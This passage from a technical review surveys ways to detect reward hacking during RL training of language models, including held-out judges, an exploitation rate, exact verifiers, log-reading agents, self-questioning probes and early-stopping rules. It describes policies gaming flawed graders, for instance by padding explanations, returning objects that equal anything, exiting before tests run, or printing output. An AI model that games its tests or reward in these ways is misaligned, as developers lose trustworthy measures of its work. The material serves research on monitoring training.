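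The trend was also noisy. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimated rate fell a thousandfold while the measured rate rose by half. A developer who compared just those two estimates would have concluded that the hack was becoming less likely.

Even with an accurate estimate, a developer couldn't predict when a hack will become common. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 RL runs on coding problems with known loopholes, and defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the responses were hacks. Some policies that hacked more often before training reached this point much later than others that hacked less. The timing also depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per prompt, and it varied between runs with the same settings.

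Deng and colleagues got better predictions by fitting a simple simulator to ten earlier runs of a smaller model. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for predictions based on five real runs with the target settings. The simulator needs a reliable hack detector because it learns from responses already labelled as correct, hacked or neither, not from log-probabilities. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) instead forecasts hacking by questioning the model about solutions.

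### Can old logs reveal a hacking policy?

Importance sampling can also evaluate a new policy using only responses that an old policy has already produced. The old policy serves as the proposal, and a response gets a high weight if the new policy is much more likely to produce it than the old one. If the two policies favor very different responses, a few responses carry most of the weight and the ESS collapses. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a single-author post on the forum LessWrong from August 2026, examines whether this collapse could be a sign of hacking.

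In Wordle, a player has six turns to guess a secret word, and after each guess learns which letters are in the right place and which are in the word but in the wrong place. The experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and allowed only 156 words, which made it possible to calculate the exact probability of every guess. The flawed reward gave too much credit for letters in the wrong place. The measure of true quality gave credit for solving the puzzle, and more for solving it quickly.

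Seven attempts to produce a hacking policy with GRPO failed. In the sixth, the policy began to prolong its games for extra reward, but it had stopped by the end of training. The author therefore built the hacking policies by distillation, training the model to imitate a scripted player that pursued the flawed reward. A policy counted as hacking if it scored higher than the starting model on the flawed reward but lower on true quality. One of them solved 64.5% of games, compared with the starting model's 53.0%, but it solved them so slowly that its quality score fell from 0.245 to 0.207.

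The logs came from 2,000 games played by an honestly trained policy, which chose 15% of its guesses at random so that every allowed word had some chance of being guessed. The table gives each new policy's ESS as a share of those games. The last column gives the share of the new policy's guesses to which the old policy assigned only about the minimum probability.

| New policy | True quality | ESS | Guesses the old policy almost never made |
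|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, slightly different settings | about the same | 0.64 | 5% |
| Trained on the flawed reward, didn't hack | about the same | 0.48 | 2% |
| Honest, much improved | much better | 0.03 | 1% |
| Worse on both measures | worse | 0.12 | 12% |
| First counted as hacking, later retracted | about the same | 0.00 | 12% |
| Hacking, solves more games | somewhat worse | 0.00 | 15% |
| Hacking, mild version | much worse | 0.00 | 16% |
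| Hacking, severe version | much worse | 0.00 | 15% |

All three hacking policies had an ESS of 0.00. But the best honest policy's ESS was also below the author's reliability threshold of 0.05, while the policy that was worse on both measures passed it. A low ESS therefore identified policies that played differently, whether they played better or worse.

The next experiment tested whether the diagnostics detect hacking specifically or any difference between policies. An honest policy's sampling temperature was changed so that its weights had about the same variance as those of the hacking policy that solved more games. The two were then compared on six diagnostics, including ESS and the largest weight. Three of the six separated the pair perfectly across 20 subsets of the logs, but all the subsets came from the same two policies, so they can't show that the difference is typical of hacking.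 To count as specific to hacking, a diagnostic also had to follow the gap between flawed reward and true quality more closely than it followed the variance of the weights. None of the six passed. ESS came closest, with a correlation of magnitude 0.44 when 0.50 was required, and even this is doubtful because the gap was estimated with the same unstable weights.

### Unusual choices as a warning sign

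The last column of the table looks more promising. Every clearly honest policy drew at most 5% of its guesses from words that the old policy almost never chose, while every policy that got worse drew at least 12%. The author treats this share as a candidate signal, not a hacking detector.

The retracted policy weakens the case for this signal. In two repeat runs, its training recipe left true quality almost unchanged. Yet 12% of the retracted policy's guesses were ones the old policy almost never made, the same share as for the policy that got worse. The hacking policies and the retracted one all learned from versions of the same scripted player, so the signal may only reflect that player's unusual vocabulary.

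The experiment also used only one small model, one flawed reward and one seed for these measurements. It didn't test an honest policy with unusual preferences, or a hacking policy that sticks to familiar guesses. The second case probably matters more for language models, because much of the wrongly credited text in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs left out a required detail or only implied it, and an answer can do that without unusual words.

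Longer outputs would also make the ESS less useful, because the weight of a response is the product of the probability ratios of all its tokens. A Wordle game has at most six guesses, but a medical answer can have hundreds of tokens. A difference of only 0.02 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 500 tokens, which requires about 22,000 responses by Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule. Ordinary improvement could easily change a policy that much.

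### A changed policy and a worse policy

Importance weights are computed only from the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same text, so they can show that a policy has changed but not whether the change is good. In the Wordle experiment, a developer who rejected every policy with an ESS below 0.05 would have discarded the one with the highest true quality and kept one that had got worse. A collapse in ESS is therefore a reason to evaluate the new policy directly.

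EleutherAI's estimates measure something harmful only because the secure checker determines which responses count as hacks. The researchers also needed examples of hacked solutions to train the copy that supplied the openings. Importance sampling can therefore reduce the number of responses a developer has to check, but only for a hack that is already known.

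## How does the gap compare with held-out reward checks?

Unlike importance sampling, a held-out reward check can work even if nobody knows the hack in advance. A grader not used in training scores the responses users would receive, and a fall in its score is a warning whatever the cause. Measuring the gap doesn't involve scoring those responses, so a held-out check can catch gibberish and other separate hacks that barely change the gap. It catches less if the held-out grader makes the same mistakes as the grader used in training.

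### A second grader of the same kind

This kind of check is older than rubric rewards. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) split a set of human comparisons in half and trained a separate preference model on each half to score responses. One model supplied the reward for RL, while the other only scored the policy. The two scores agreed closely at first, but the training model's score later rose above the other, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit quirks of the training model. Larger preference models were harder to exploit.

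Splitting the data catches mistakes that depend on which comparisons a model was trained on, but not mistakes that both models share. If the people making the comparisons tended to favour long answers, both models would reward length and their scores would rise together.

### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues used different and stronger graders for their check, and looked at individual criteria as well as total scores. Their exploitation rate covers only the criteria that the training verifier has just started to credit, and gives the share that the whole panel rejects:

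$$\text{ExploitationRate}(t) = \frac{\sum w\, N^{(t)} J^{(t)}}{\sum w\, N^{(t)}}$$

The sums run over all prompts and criteria, and $w$ is a criterion's weight. $N^{(t)}$ is 1 if the training verifier credits the criterion at checkpoint $t$ but didn't at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. $J^{(t)}$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it.

The table shows how this works for one answer about a minor burn.

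| Criterion | Weight | Verifier, previous checkpoint | Verifier, now | Panel members who reject it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water, and for how long | 5 | not met | met | 3 |
| Says when to see a doctor | 3 | not met | met | 0 |
| Warns against ice and butter | 2 | not met | met | 2 |
| Says to cover the burn with a clean dressing | 4 | met | met | 3 |

The first three criteria are new credits, with a total weight of 10. The panel unanimously rejects only the first of them, so the rate is 5/10, or 50%. It would be 70% if a majority were enough. The verifier is also wrong about the dressing, but that mistake isn't new, so it doesn't count.

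With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, but it stayed between 15% and 28% with the strong verifier. It also rose about 25 points from near 39% in the 14B and 32B medical runs with the weak verifier, so the rise isn't limited to the smallest model.

These figures show which criteria the policy is exploiting, and the gap can't do that. They are less useful for choosing a checkpoint. The science run began at 63%, while its reference reward was still rising, and the medical run ended at 65%, after its reference reward had started to fall, so no single threshold would have worked for both. The rate also ignores criteria that the policy stops meeting, so it can't show whether real gains still outweigh real losses. The reference reward, which uses the same panel verdicts, does show this.

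The rate could rise without any new exploitation. The policy generates a new response at every checkpoint, so a borderline criterion can lose and regain credit by chance. As real improvement slows, these chance credits become a larger share of the total. The flat rates under the strong verifier suggest that chance isn't the whole explanation, but a more accurate verifier would also give fewer chance credits. A developer could measure the effect by sampling two sets of responses from the same checkpoint and calculating the rate between them.

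### How reliable is the panel?

The exploitation rate is only as reliable as the panel's rejections. The panel's macro-F1 against human experts is about 80. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the two training verifiers on the same labels, which gives a baseline for judging the panel's score.

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, the weak verifier | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, the strong verifier | 80.2 | 80.1 |
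| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

A score of about 80 may be close to the practical limit because human experts disagree too, and the researchers put that score within the range of agreement between human graders on similar benchmarks. The weak verifier scores 4 to 6 points lower than the panel, which supports treating the panel as a better grader in the weak-verifier runs.

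The panel has no such advantage over the strong verifier. It rejected 15% to 28% of the strong verifier's new credits, but it may often have been wrong to do so. Human labels for a sample of these disagreements would show how often the panel was wrong.

Mahmoud and colleagues call the exploitation rate a lower bound because it leaves out every case in which any panel member accepts the criterion. It is a lower bound only if the unanimous rejections are almost always right. A macro-F1 of 80 doesn't establish that, because it averages over passes and fails.

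Language-model graders may also share weaknesses. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many incorrect credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both. If a panel member tends to make the same kinds of mistake, the panel will fail to reject some incorrect credits.

### A stronger judge on new prompts

In the panel check, the evaluation prompts and rubrics come from the same dataset as the training ones. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) replaced the prompts and rubrics as well as the judge. They trained Qwen3 models on RubricHub with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, the models answered questions from a different benchmark, and both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers. The medical models answered 1,000 questions from HealthBench-Hard, the difficult part of HealthBench. The science models answered 368 ResearchQA questions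 that were not in the training data.

The protocol tracks four quantities:

- the gold score, which is the stronger judge's score on the new questions
- the training judge's score on the same answers minus the gold score
- the overclaim fraction, the share of all criteria that the training judge marks as met and the stronger judge rejects
- the training judge's score on training prompts with the full rubric, which shows whether a remedy has simply slowed learning

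The warning sign is a gold score that falls while the training judge's score rises. The size of the difference matters less, because if the stronger judge were always five points too harsh, the gold score would be five points lower throughout but still peak at the same step. But if the stronger judge became harsher as the answers changed, it could create a false peak, and the protocol can't rule that out.

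In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The difference between the judges' scores grew from 29 to 44 points. At step 600, the training judge credited 87.7% of the criteria, but the stronger judge rejected nearly half of those credits. In science, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak, far more than the reference reward fell in any of the runs that tested the gap.

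The science collapse would have been easy to spot without the gap, by plotting response length or reading a few answers. Late in training, every answer reached the length limit, and the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

Yang and colleagues also tested a remedy called rubric dropout, which randomly removes some criteria from the reward at each training step so that the policy can't rely on any one criterion being rewarded every time. The same criteria are removed for every response to a prompt. The table gives gold scores for the 8-billion-parameter models, with late averages taken over steps 400 to 600.

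| Criteria removed | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late average | Science, peak | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mostly reduced the later decline and changed the peaks much less. Removing half the criteria raised the late average by 7.0 points in science and about 2 in medicine. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have beaten its late average by 17.1 points in science and 3.0 in medicine. The peaks are slightly overstated because each is the best of about 30 noisy measurements, but a developer with a reliable stopping check would probably still gain more from it than from dropout. The two also work together. Each configuration had only one run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

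Testing on new prompts shows whether improvements carry over, which neither the gap nor the panel check does. But the judge is still a language model with a rubric, so if the new rubrics also mostly reward answers for what they include, padding can raise the gold score too.

### An exact check on every response

A judge's errors would not matter if a program could calculate the true reward. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where a program can do this. A list of rules decides whether to allow or block an AI agent's action. The action is described by ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, with 124,416 possible combinations. The model must explain a decision by naming the features that caused it.

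A program finds every minimal sufficient reason, meaning a smallest set of features that settles the decision whatever values the others take. The true reward combines precision, the share of cited features that belong to such a reason, with recall, the share of a reason's features that the model cites. Suppose a decision has a single reason with three features, and the model cites those three plus five irrelevant ones. Its precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1, so its F1 score is

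$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \tfrac{3}{8} \times 1}{\tfrac{3}{8} + 1} \approx 0.55$$

A verifier that only asks whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision would give full marks.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model against seven kinds of flawed verifier for 150 steps and also calculated the true reward of every response. The model began at 0.731 on rule lists it hadn't trained on. Two runs against the exact reward ended at 0.838 and 0.905. The flawed verifiers produced four patterns, shown here with one example each. Paired figures come from two seeds.

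| Pattern | The verifier's flaw | Final training reward | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | ignores irrelevant features in the explanation | 1.000, 0.988 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Starvation | checks only whether the decision is right | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Dilution | misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.515, 0.346 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Harmless error | uses a rule list with one rule missing | 0.619, 0.458 | 0.875, 0.840 |

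In the padding runs, the number of cited features rose from between five and six to about eight. In the starvation run, nearly every response got the decision right and earned the same reward, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. Random misreading wasted part of the learning signal without favouring a particular hack. The verifier with the missing rule scored explanations too low but usually ranked them correctly. Ranking matters most because the training algorithm compares responses to the same prompt.

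The training reward was highest in the runs that ended with poor explanations and much lower in the runs that ended with the best ones, so it would have been a very misleading way to choose between these models. The log-probabilities might not have distinguished all four patterns either, because a starved policy and one that has learned all it can both barely change.

Arunkumar and colleagues could also test a verifier before training by measuring how often it preferred the worse of two explanations. This selection error was 50.4% (no better than chance) for the verifier that checked only the decision, 20.8% for the one that ignored irrelevant features, and 9.0% for a Claude Haiku judge. Training with the Haiku judge ended at 0.865, about the same as training with the exact reward. A held-out judge may likewise be good enough for choosing a checkpoint if it ranks checkpoints correctly, even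 when its scores are too high or too low.

The amount of damage was less predictable than the pattern. In the original runs, the policy's true reward was 0.218 lower with the verifier that ignored irrelevant features than with exact training. In ten runs with different software, models and settings, it was lower every time, but only by 0.017 to 0.096. None of the several explanations tested accounted for the difference. The task is also much simpler than medical advice, where no program can list every valid reason for an answer.

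### Reading the training logs

A developer without a better grader can still look for suspicious habits in the responses. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language-model agent could do this. The researchers created an environment, CHERRL, that gives each response its ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 if it shows a chosen habit, such as praising itself or using particular words. They recorded the bonus separately, so they know when the policy starts to exploit it.

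They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which the average bonus and the share of high-scoring responses with the habit both passed their thresholds. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds, which gave a range of onset steps and a most common one. Six of their eight settings produced hacking.

After training, the agent received the saved prompts, responses, rubrics and total rewards, but not the separate bonus. It compared early and late checkpoints, formed a hypothesis about what had changed, then searched the steps in between more closely. The table shows its results with the Qwen3.5-plus model.

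| Habit rewarded | Task | Onset | Range | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | following instructions | 478 | 478–492 | 482 |
| Particular words | following instructions | 116 | 115–161 | 132 |
| Three-part format | following instructions | 301 | 301–443 | 383 |
| Particular words | health questions | 91 | 91–95 | 86 |
| Friendly closing | health questions | 68 | 68–79 | 75 |
| Self-praise | health questions | 460 | 460–466 | 454 |

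The estimates were off by 20 steps on average, and the largest error, 82 steps, came from a habit that spread gradually. General-purpose coding agents given the same logs were off by 33 to 70 steps on average. A simpler monitor that read the model's reasoning at 16 fixed steps missed three of the six cases. Each run of the agent used about 1.7 million tokens and cost roughly five cents.

These results are encouraging, but the conditions favoured the agent. All six runs contained hacking, so we don't know how often it would raise a false alarm. The agent also had the complete logs, including late responses in which the habit was obvious. During a live run, it would have to recognise the habit while it was still rare. It didn't always identify the cause correctly. In the health run that rewarded particular words, it reported that responses had become longer, even though its evidence included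 the rewarded phrase.

The artificial habits also left visible traces, whereas much of the exploitation in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs consisted of missing or only implied details, which a reader could easily overlook. The point where a habit begins isn't necessarily the best place to stop training, because the policy may still be improving in other ways.

### Asking the policy about its own solutions

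Beigi and colleagues looked for an earlier sign by testing whether the policy understands how to fool its grader. They call this ability PRIME (Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation). Their main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests. A program could pass without solving the problem, for example by returning an object that compares as equal to anything or by exiting before the tests ran.

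At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the policy a problem and a solution, without any test results, and asked whether the solution solves the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and whether there is a way to pass the tests without solving the problem. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each reply from 0 to 5. The method therefore still uses judges, but they grade the policy's understanding of the tests instead of its solutions.

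The pass rate on the training tests rose to 86%, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. By the end, about 65% of solutions were hacks. The PRIME scores rose before hacking became common. The ability to judge correctness appeared first, then the ability to predict what the tests would accept, and then the ability to find exploits. Beigi and colleagues report that high scores predicted later hacking even at checkpoints where few solutions were hacks.

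A high score doesn't mean the answers have got worse. When the researchers switched to a reward based on the complete tests, hacking became uncommon but the scores stayed high. Hacking returned quickly once they restored the flawed reward. A developer could reasonably treat a rising score as a reason to fix the tests or check the policy more often, but stopping training then might miss real improvement.

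Nobody appears to have tried this on rubric rewards. One could ask the policy whether an answer meets a criterion and whether the training verifier would credit it. The weak verifier's errors may be harder for a policy to describe than a fault in a test program, so the policy could learn to exploit them without being able to explain how.

### What the checks cost

The main argument for the gap is its lower cost, but the saving is smaller than Mahmoud and colleagues' description of the panel implies. They describe three judge calls for every criterion of every prompt, which would be roughly 23,300 calls per checkpoint with about 26 criteria per prompt and 300 prompts. Their grading template covers all of a prompt's criteria in one call, so three judges need only 900 calls. Grading each criterion separately changed agreement with the medical experts by less than 1.5 points, so combining them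 seems to lose little accuracy.

Computing the gap requires 3,000 generated responses per checkpoint, each scored twice. The panel requires only 300 responses, but also the 900 outside calls. Calculating the exploitation rate requires another 300 calls to the training verifier, which take little compute.

For a rough price estimate, we assume each grading call uses 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Yang and colleagues list GPT-4o-mini at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at $3 and $15. The table uses the Sonnet price for every stronger judge, although the models in the panel may cost more.

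| Use | Calls | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training verifier, one medical run | about 1,000,000 | $1,050 |
| One stronger judge, 20 checkpoints | 6,000 | $144 |
| Three-judge panel, 20 checkpoints | 18,000 | $432 |

By this estimate, one stronger judge adds about 14% to the grading cost, and a panel adds about 41%. Computing the gap probably costs less. If the responses average 1,400 tokens, each checkpoint requires generating 4.2 million tokens, which takes about seven minutes at 10,000 tokens a second, plus some time for scoring.

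The saving is modest, at least for a run of this size. A developer who can afford a million calls to a weak verifier can usually afford 6,000 to a better one, such as GPT-OSS-120B, which matched human experts about as well as the panel did. The gap is more attractive if the prompts are too confidential to send to an outside model, if no better judge exists, or if the only better judge is a human expert. Developers can also run the held-out checks less often and use the gap to monitor the checkpoints in between.

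How independent a check is from the training reward matters as much as the resources it needs. A check that repeats the training verifier's mistakes can give false reassurance, so the last column of the table lists the errors each method is likely to share with the verifier.

| Check | What it needs | What it detects | Errors it may share with the training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second preference model | a separate set of human comparisons | exploitation of one preference model's quirks | biases of the people who made the comparisons |
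| Reference reward and exploitation rate | stronger judges and the rubrics | credit that better judges reject, criterion by criterion | faults in the rubrics, and mistakes common to language-model judges |
| Stronger judge on new prompts | a stronger judge and a separate benchmark with its own rubrics | a decline that carries over to new questions | mistakes common to language-model judges, and a preference for answers that include more |
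| Exact check | a task with a true reward that a program can calculate | any loss of true reward, in every response | none, if the program captures the goal |
| Log-reading agent | saved responses and rewards, and a capable language model | visible habits that spread during training | overlooking missing or implied details |
| PRIME score | the policy, problems with solutions, and judges for its replies | knowledge of how to fool the grader | exploits that neither the policy nor the judges recognise |
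| Self-internalization gap | a rubric for each prompt and the policy's log-probabilities | movement away from what the policy writes with the rubric | faults in the rubrics, and misreadings that the policy has learned from the verifier |

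## How would a stopping rule work during a live run?

Mahmoud and colleagues located the gap's peaks after training had ended, when they could compare every checkpoint. A developer at step 250 of a live run sees only the values so far. If the gap has just widened, that could be the start of a decline or a brief dip. The developer has to train further to find out which, and a stopping rule sets in advance how long to wait.

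### What a rule has to specify

Stopping rules of this kind come from supervised learning, where developers usually end training when the error on held-out examples begins to rise. *Early Stopping without a Validation Set* (2017) replaced the held-out examples with an internal signal, statistics of the gradients (the directions in which training pushes the weights). That method is meant to detect when a model has begun to fit the noise in a limited dataset, which is a different problem from a weak reward. A verifier that keeps making the same mistake pushes the policy consistently in one direction, so gradient statistics probably wouldn't reveal the mistake.

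A stopping rule based on the gap needs a set interval between checkpoints, which was 25 steps in the runs of Mahmoud and colleagues. The rule may also average the latest few values of the gap to reduce the effect of one odd measurement. With a minimum drop, the rule ignores any fall below the best value that is smaller than a set amount. Training ends after a set number of consecutive checkpoints without a new best value, called the patience. The developer also has to keep a copy of the best checkpoint, because the policy will be past its peak by the time the rule stops the run.

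The default settings of existing tools can be a poor fit. *EarlyStopping* in Keras, a neural network library, has a default patience of zero, so it stops at the first check without an improvement. By default, it also keeps the latest weights instead of restoring the best ones. Its minimum-change setting is the smallest change that counts as an improvement, according to the Posit documentation for the same tool, so raising it makes training stop sooner. This is the opposite of raising the minimum drop needed to trigger a stop.

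Waiting longer before stopping can give a better result, but it takes more training time. Prechelt's *Early Stopping* compared 14 rules over 1,296 training runs of small supervised networks. One of the error curves had 16 local minima before the error rose for good. Slower rules gave results about 4% better on average but took about four times as long. These figures won't carry over to RL on language models, but the trade-off should.

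### Ten invented checkpoints

The numbers in this table are invented. In this example run, the gap and the reference reward both peak at step 300, and the gap dips slightly at step 200.

| Step | Gap | Average of the last three gaps | Reference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.300 | | 0.280 |
| 100 | −0.240 | | 0.310 |
| 150 | −0.200 | −0.247 | 0.330 |
| 200 | −0.205 | −0.215 | 0.340 |
| 250 | −0.170 | −0.192 | 0.360 |
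| 300 | −0.150 | −0.175 | 0.380 |
| 350 | −0.158 | −0.159 | 0.378 |
| 400 | −0.155 | −0.154 | 0.375 |
| 450 | −0.165 | −0.159 | 0.370 |
| 500 | −0.175 | −0.165 | 0.360 |

With a patience of one checkpoint and no smoothing, training stops at step 200 because of the dip, and the developer keeps the checkpoint from step 150. That checkpoint has a reference reward of 0.330, and the run misses most of the later improvement.

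With a patience of four, the dip does not stop the run because the gap reaches a new best at step 250. After the peak, the gap sets no new best at steps 350, 400, 450 or 500, so the rule stops the run at step 500. The run lasts 200 steps longer than necessary, but the developer still has the best checkpoint if they saved it. Otherwise, they have only the policy from step 500, whose reward is 0.360.

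Other settings fall between these two. A rule that stops the run once the gap is more than 0.010 below its best value is not triggered by the dip and stops at step 450. Smoothing removes the dip, but the smoothed gap peaks at step 400, two checkpoints late, because each average includes older values. A developer who smooths the gap to decide when to stop should therefore check the unsmoothed values before choosing a checkpoint.

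### How much does a bad stopping point cost?

Stopping regret is the reference reward a developer loses by keeping checkpoint $\hat t$ instead of the best one:

$$\text{regret}(\hat t) = \max_t R^{\text{ref}}_t - R^{\text{ref}}_{\hat t}$$

In the invented run, the regret is 0.050 with a patience of one and zero with a patience of four. Mahmoud and colleagues calculated regret for the three model sizes they trained on medical prompts with the weak verifier. Following the gap lost at most 0.13% of reference reward, while following the training reward lost between 0.45% and 1.81%.

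These percentages are probably points on a 100-point scale, not shares of the peak. In the 7B run, the reference reward fell from 0.3789 at step 250 to 0.3597 at step 450. That is a drop of 1.9 points, or 5.1% of the peak, and only the 1.9 figure is close to the reported range.

The lower end of the range for training reward, a regret of 0.45, is odd. In the 32B run, the reference reward peaked at the last checkpoint, so keeping that checkpoint would have given zero regret. A regret of 0.45 is possible only if the training reward peaked earlier, perhaps at step 375, when the reference reward was at least 0.45 points below its final value. But the reference reward had been within 0.13 points of that value at step 325, so the later gap could easily be noise.

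Both ways of choosing a checkpoint therefore lost little in these runs. A loss of 1.8 points is about a seventh of what the 7B model gained from RL, so it is worth avoiding, but choosing a better verifier mattered more. The figures for the gap also assume that the developer sees the whole run before choosing. A live rule that stopped during an early dip could easily lose more than choosing by training reward did.

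With a patience of four checkpoints and no earlier false alarm, the rule would have stopped the 7B run at step 350 of 475 and the 14B run at step 300 of 450. Based on the run times that Mahmoud and colleagues report, this would have saved roughly 150 and 320 GPU-hours, respectively. It would have saved nothing in the 32B run, which ended before the rule would have stopped it.

Amari, Murata and colleagues showed that early stopping in supervised learning brings only a small gain when there are enough training examples, even for someone who knows the best stopping time. Their theory concerns overfitting to a sample, though, and a faulty reward can do much more damage. A reliable stopping rule could be very valuable in a run like one Gupta and Joshi list, in which a small model learned to exploit its grader and its score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 71.11% to 31.16%.

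### Is a drop real?

A developer can check whether a drop is larger than the measurement noise by resampling the prompts, a method called the bootstrap. In the steps below, $\Delta_{a,i}$ and $\Delta_{b,i}$ are the average gaps for prompt $i$ at an earlier and a later checkpoint.

1. Calculate the change $d_i = \Delta_{b,i} - \Delta_{a,i}$ for each of the 300 prompts.
2. Draw 300 prompts at random from this set, allowing repeats, and average their changes.
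3. Do this 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

If the whole range is below zero, the gap has probably widened. For example, suppose the change averages −0.010 across 300 prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The standard error is $0.06/\sqrt{300} = 0.0035$, so the range runs from about −0.017 to −0.003.

Both measurements should use the same prompts, because some prompts always have a wider gap than others and subtracting prompt by prompt removes these differences. If the gap varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.15, comparing two separate sets of 300 prompts would give a margin of about ±0.024, which would hide the drop.

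The same calculation works for the reference reward and shows that small regrets are hard to measure. Assuming that changes in reward have a standard deviation of 0.15 across prompts, 300 prompts would give a margin of about ±0.017, or 1.7 points. A loss of 1.81 points would be just large enough to detect, but detecting a loss of 0.13 points would take about 51,000 prompts.

A live rule also repeatedly compares new checkpoints with the best value so far. That value is likely to be partly luck, so later checkpoints will tend to look worse even if nothing has changed. Remeasuring the best checkpoint with new prompts and responses before stopping would reduce this bias.

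Resampling prompts keeps both sets of weights fixed, so it is appropriate for choosing between two saved checkpoints, but it can't show whether the same rule, or the same stopping step, would work with another seed. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with a language-model judge in which five of ten seeds collapsed, mostly into empty answers. The interval from any one of those runs could have been narrow without indicating what happened in the others.

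### A stopping rule with a guarantee

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule that provably stops training before the true reward starts to fall. The rule uses no outside grader during training, but the developer must supply an upper limit on how much the training reward differs from the true reward.

The vector $\eta$ describes a policy by how often it takes each possible action in each situation, with later actions counting less. A reward function is also a vector, with one value for each action in each situation, and a policy's expected total reward is the dot product of the two. The difference between two reward functions can then be expressed as an angle. At 0° they rank all policies the same way, and larger angles mean more disagreement.

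Suppose training moves the policy in a direction at an angle $\varphi$ to the training reward, and the true reward is at most an angle $\theta$ from the training reward. The true reward is then at most $\varphi + \theta$ from the direction of movement, so it must be rising if $\varphi + \theta$ is below 90°. This is the same as requiring $\cos\varphi > \sin\theta$. The developer can calculate $\cos\varphi$ from how fast the training reward rises for each unit of distance the policy moves. The rule keeps the first checkpoint $i$ for which

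$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1}) - J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\, \lVert R_1 \rVert$$

where $J_1$ is the policy's expected training reward and $\lVert R_1 \rVert$ is the length of the training reward's vector, without any part that is the same for every policy. If $\theta$ is 30°, training stops when the reward rises at less than half the fastest possible rate. If $\theta$ is 60°, it stops at 87% of that rate. (The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality the wrong way round, so anyone implementing the rule should follow the formula above.)

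If the angle $\theta$ is within the assumed limit, the true reward can't fall before the rule stops training. If the training reward also rises more and more slowly per unit of distance, the rule picks the checkpoint with the highest worst-case true reward. But if $\theta$ is larger than the limit, the policy may get as bad as it would have without the rule.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as an agent moving around a grid. The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 experiments without the rule and in none with it, but the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule stops training as soon as any true reward within the limit could fall, even though most would still be rising. This loss may be acceptable if a decline would be dangerous. In runs like those of Mahmoud and colleagues,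 where training to the end lost less than two points, such a cautious rule could easily do more harm than good.

The rule would also be difficult to apply to a language model. The vector $\eta$ would need an entry for every possible next token after every possible partial response. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using expert judgments to estimate $\theta$, which would again require an external judge. An estimate based on ordinary responses could be too low, because it would leave out verifier errors on text that the policy hasn't yet learned to write.

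### Why the checks have to continue

A developer who stopped checking after several good results would miss a rebound in hacking like the one in Wu and Tang's programming runs. At first, the models' hacks failed because their own solutions couldn't pass the new tests they had substituted. When hacking returned, the models used simple print statements, which always succeeded. Gupta and Joshi list a final hack rate of 99.9% for one of the models, which solved only 1.2% of problems correctly.

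The developer can't know how long it will be before the policy starts hacking the reward again. Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, and the lower the limit, the sooner hacking returned. The timing therefore depends on how much reward the policy can earn from correct solutions, which varies with the model and the problems. Several good checks in a row are weak evidence about later steps, especially on hard problems.

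Checks can also be too far apart. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a perfectly accurate checker supplied the reward on some training steps. When it was used every 10 steps, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but it had to be used every 2 steps to prevent collapse. The experiment used the checker to train the policy, not to monitor it, but the result suggests that a policy can deteriorate well within a 25-step interval. A checkpoint saved before the deterioration began would limit the loss.

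### Combining the gap with held-out checks

The design below is a proposal, and nobody appears to have tested it. It uses the gap to decide when to run extra held-out checks, but only the held-out score can end training.

1. Measure the gap every 25 steps on the same prompts, and save each checkpoint.
2. Run a held-out check every 100 steps, whatever the gap is doing.
3. Run an extra check if the gap goes two checkpoints without a new best value.
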